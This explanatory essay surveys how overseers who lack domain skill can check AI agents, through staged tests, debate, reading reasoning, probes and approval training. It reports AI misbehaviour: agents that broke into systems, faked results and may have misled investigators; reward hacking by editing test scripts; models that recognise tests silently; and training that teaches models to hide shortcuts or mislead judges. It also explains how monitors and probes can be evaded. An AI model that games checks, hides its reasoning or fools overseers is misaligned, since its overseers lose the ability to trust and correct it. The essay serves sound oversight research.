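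GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they couldn't question the unreleased model behind the rest of the agents. At least 7 percent of the records contained results that the agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

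These problems affect the argument based on what the agents already had less, because it relies on a few messages that a person can read rather than on how an AI system sorted hundreds of motives. Someone who couldn't carry out any part of the attack can still follow the argument. Finding those messages was the hard part, because the agents wrote in abbreviations that made little sense without their context.

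An investigation can also miss an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and Anthropic found it only while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

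### Would the methods reveal a greater danger?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument is based partly on alignment assessments and partly on experience with earlier models and how Anthropic trained the current ones. The report lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected.

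In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

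The doubt about the methods matters even if the conclusion is right. A clean audit multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden goal by

(1 − share of such models the audit catches) / (1 − share of harmless models it wrongly flags)

Suppose an audit never flags a harmless model. If it catches 95 percent of models with a hidden goal, a clean result cuts the odds that a model has one to a twentieth of what they were. If it catches only 10 percent, the odds fall by just a tenth. The saboteur audit suggests that 95 percent may be realistic for models that sabotage openly, but nobody has measured the detection rate for a capable model that hides its goal and knows when it is being tested. Without that rate, METR's reviewers had to rely mostly on the models' limited abilities for reassurance, which will weaken as models become more capable.

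## What helps an overseer who lacks the skill?

An overseer who can't follow an agent's work can test the agent in staged situations, have other AI systems argue about it, or look at its written reasoning and internal activity. These aids replace different parts of the missing skill, and an agent that knows about them can get around some of them.

### Staging a choice

An overseer who is deciding which of two goals an agent pursues may need only one situation in which those goals would lead to different actions. The overseer can stage such a situation and design it so that anyone could see the difference.

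The forum post *why do models task game* describes staged programming jobs for AI agents. In one, the agent has to speed up a dashboard so that its charts appear in under 150 milliseconds, and the project includes a script that measures the speed. Suppose an overseer who can't program uses a job like this to find out whether an agent is trying to make the dashboard fast or only to pass the check. An agent that is only trying to pass could edit the script, or store finished charts for the data the script uses, but neither would make the charts appear faster for other data. The overseer keeps a copy of the script and, when the agent is done, compares the two versions and times the dashboard on new data.

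If the script is the same and the charts are fast on the new data, the agent probably did the job. If the charts are fast only on the old data, the agent was more likely trying to reach the pass mark, although storing finished charts is sometimes good practice and the agent may have done it for that reason. The overseer can judge this without reading any code, but someone had to know how an agent might cheat on this job and what new data would reveal it. A staged test therefore shifts much of the skilled work from judging to preparation, which one expert can do for many overseers.

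The test fails if the agent recognizes it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes this problem in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the misaligned action, but in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. The researchers looked for the internal activity that carried this suspicion, partly by comparing how the model processed a statement that a scenario was fictional with a statement that it was real. When they suppressed that activity, the model voiced suspicion less often. It misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios in most versions of the experiment, and in up to 8 or 9 percent in some. Random changes to its activity neither reduced the voiced suspicion nor caused misbehavior.

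This doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even at its worst it misbehaved no more than its predecessor, which did so about 11 percent of the time. But the model scored zero originally partly because it suspected a test, so that score overstated how well it would behave in a real situation.

We can estimate how much such suspicion weakens a test. Suppose a model with a hidden goal acts on it in 10 percent of the scenarios it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it believes all 100 scenarios in a test are real, its chance of passing them all is about one in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). If it suspects 80 of them, it can fail only the other 20, and its chance of passing them all rises to 0.12 (0.9²⁰). A clean result then cuts the odds of a hidden goal to about an eighth of what they were. If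 it suspects all 100, a clean result provides no evidence.

The overseer can't rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model can also look worse than it is because it believes a situation isn't real, as may have happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

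More realistic tests would help, but an overseer without domain skill will find them hard to write. A novice's invented research problem may contain mistakes that an expert agent notices immediately. It is probably safer to take a real job and change one detail, such as leaving the answers where the agent can find them.

### Letting two AI systems argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less able judge decides between them. The system arguing against a wrong answer has a reason to point out the flaw in it, so the judge only has to recognize the flaw. Among overseers who can't perform the task, debate should therefore help those who can judge single steps more than those who can't.

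Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues had AI systems or people argue about a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time and caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything, debate helped less, and not consistently. Debaters in the hidden-text experiments may have helped mainly by quoting passages the judge couldn't otherwise read. An overseer who has the whole record of an agent's work but doesn't understand it has a different problem.

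Two experiments from 2026 come closer to that problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of them began with a false belief that made the false statement more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is unlikely to believe that the United States restricted an existing market for them in the 1970s.

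Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, so they were still often wrong. Talking to a single adviser made no clear difference (51 percent before, 49 percent after). When the researchers asked about a related statement that the debaters hadn't discussed, accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked best, with accuracy rising from 46 to 65 percent.

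Language models gained less from debate as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models got most of the answers right before any debate, so we can learn little from them about a judge who doesn't know the subject.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model, which was worse at the task, then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight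 to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Problems | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
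| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but still made good use of the critic, which is encouraging. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a general rule.

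Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be all an overseer needs. But critiques are unusually easy to check in programming and logic puzzles. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge only has to work through that case. An objection to a business strategy or a medical theory is rarely so decisive. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of oversight methods by Joshua Engels and others. Debate did best at a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger.

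All these judges were deciding whether an answer was right, not which goal an agent was pursuing. An overseer could have two AI systems argue about an agent's goal, using the record of its actions as evidence. A critic might find the one odd step among thousands and explain why an honest agent wouldn't have taken it. This would help only if at least one debater tried to expose the truth. Two copies of the agent might share its hidden goal and agree on an innocent explanation, much as the two deceivers in Deception Chess could outvote the honest adviser. If the record fits both goals equally well, even an honest critic has no evidence that distinguishes them.

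### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer can often read the agent's plan in this chain of thought instead of inferring it from the actions. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* gives the example of an agent that had to repair a small collection of code. Its reasoning revealed that it was reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't want. Someone who can't read code can still understand a written plan that says to satisfy the tests without making the repair.

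Reading the agents' reasoning might also have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though Henry points out that the system wasn't running at the time. OpenAI's estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the attack, but other agents may write less candidly.

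Google found by accident that training can make a model's reasoning less candid. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

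An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The penalized run was small and wasn't used in any model Google released. Google cites it as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

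Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. As with the plagiarized novels, a few cases may be enough to show that a model tends to cheat, but a model with a rarer and more serious aim might never mention it.

Even if developers avoid such penalties, they can still lose information because newer models need to write down less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what their reasoning contains. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for this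 ability didn't exist yet. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Reading internal activity

A model that leaves a plan out of its written reasoning still has to compute it. Researchers can examine its activations, the numbers a neural network calculates while it processes text, without the model's cooperation. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to recognize when a particular concept is active.

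Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that describes a model's activations in sentences. One language model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the description has to contain enough information for the reconstruction to succeed. With this method, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized tests without saying so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, the agents did better with this tool than without it.

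Such a tool could help an overseer who lacks domain skill, since a non-expert can understand a sentence saying that the agent suspects it is being tested. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description may sound plausible and be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic now relies on such tools to some extent. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was working well enough to inform the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary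 line of defense.

Signals from inside a model call for caution. Henry, who builds probes, says his detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. An agent that guards a company against theft has to think about theft as much as a thief does. A signal may also disappear when the task changes. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern didn't hold on another set of texts. Other researchers got a probe to miss every case it should have caught, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act in complex surroundings, the cases where an unskilled overseer needs them most.

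The overseer also needs access to the model's internals, which its developer may not provide. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading that model's internal activity instead. This might show that a situation looks like a test, but the smaller model may not have the same goal as the agent.

An unreliable tool can still help if it catches cases that other tools miss. Suppose an overseer reads the reasoning of a model like Google's at the end of its training, and misses the 36 percent of shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. Adding an internal monitor that catches half of all shortcuts, whether or not the model mentions them, would reduce the share missed to 18 percent. A monitor that caught only the shortcuts the model mentions would not help.

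### Training an agent on approval

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that an overseer, either a person or another model, approves. If the overseer can't check the answers, training rewards those that look right, even if they're wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then had people with limited time judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but not more correct, and people approved wrong answers more often.

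An invented example shows how this can happen even if the model never sets out to deceive anyone. Suppose a model can either put its effort into getting the answer right or spend some of it on making the answer look good:

| | Effort on accuracy | Effort on appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 40% |
| Correct answers the judge approves | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the judge approves | 30% | 80% |
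| All answers the judge approves | 60% | 84% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 75% | 43% |

Training on approval favors the second approach. The developers see approval rise from 60 to 84 percent and may believe the model is improving, while its answers are getting worse. The judge's approval also comes to provide almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Before training, approval triples the odds that an answer is correct (0.90/0.30), but afterward it multiplies them by only 1.1 (0.90/0.80).

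Debate might make such training safer. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that tried it. In one, Wells and others trained debaters with a weaker language model as judge. This raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, Kenton and others found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI system's judgments. Debate may therefore help an overseer who can't check the work to train a better model, though the overseer can't be sure the model isn't also learning to fool them.

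Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge who rejects a correct answer during training only withholds a reward, while one who approves a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. The critics in their study mainly reduced wrong approvals, so they should be useful in training, though the researchers didn't train any models with them.

Training on approval also makes it harder to tell which goal an agent pursues. An agent that wants approval earns the same reward as one that wants to do the task well when the overseer judges correctly, and more when the overseer is mistaken. Training therefore favors the agent whose goal the overseer is least able to detect.

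To notice this, a developer could keep some problems with known answers out of training and regularly show the model's answers to judges who don't have the key. Someone has to supply the key, but the developer then only has to count how many wrong answers the judges approve. In the example above, that share would rise from 30 to 80 percent. This would show that the model had become better at persuading its judges, but the model could still be either one of Cotra's Sycophants, which want approval, or one that sincerely tries to answer correctly and has picked up a style that people find convincing.
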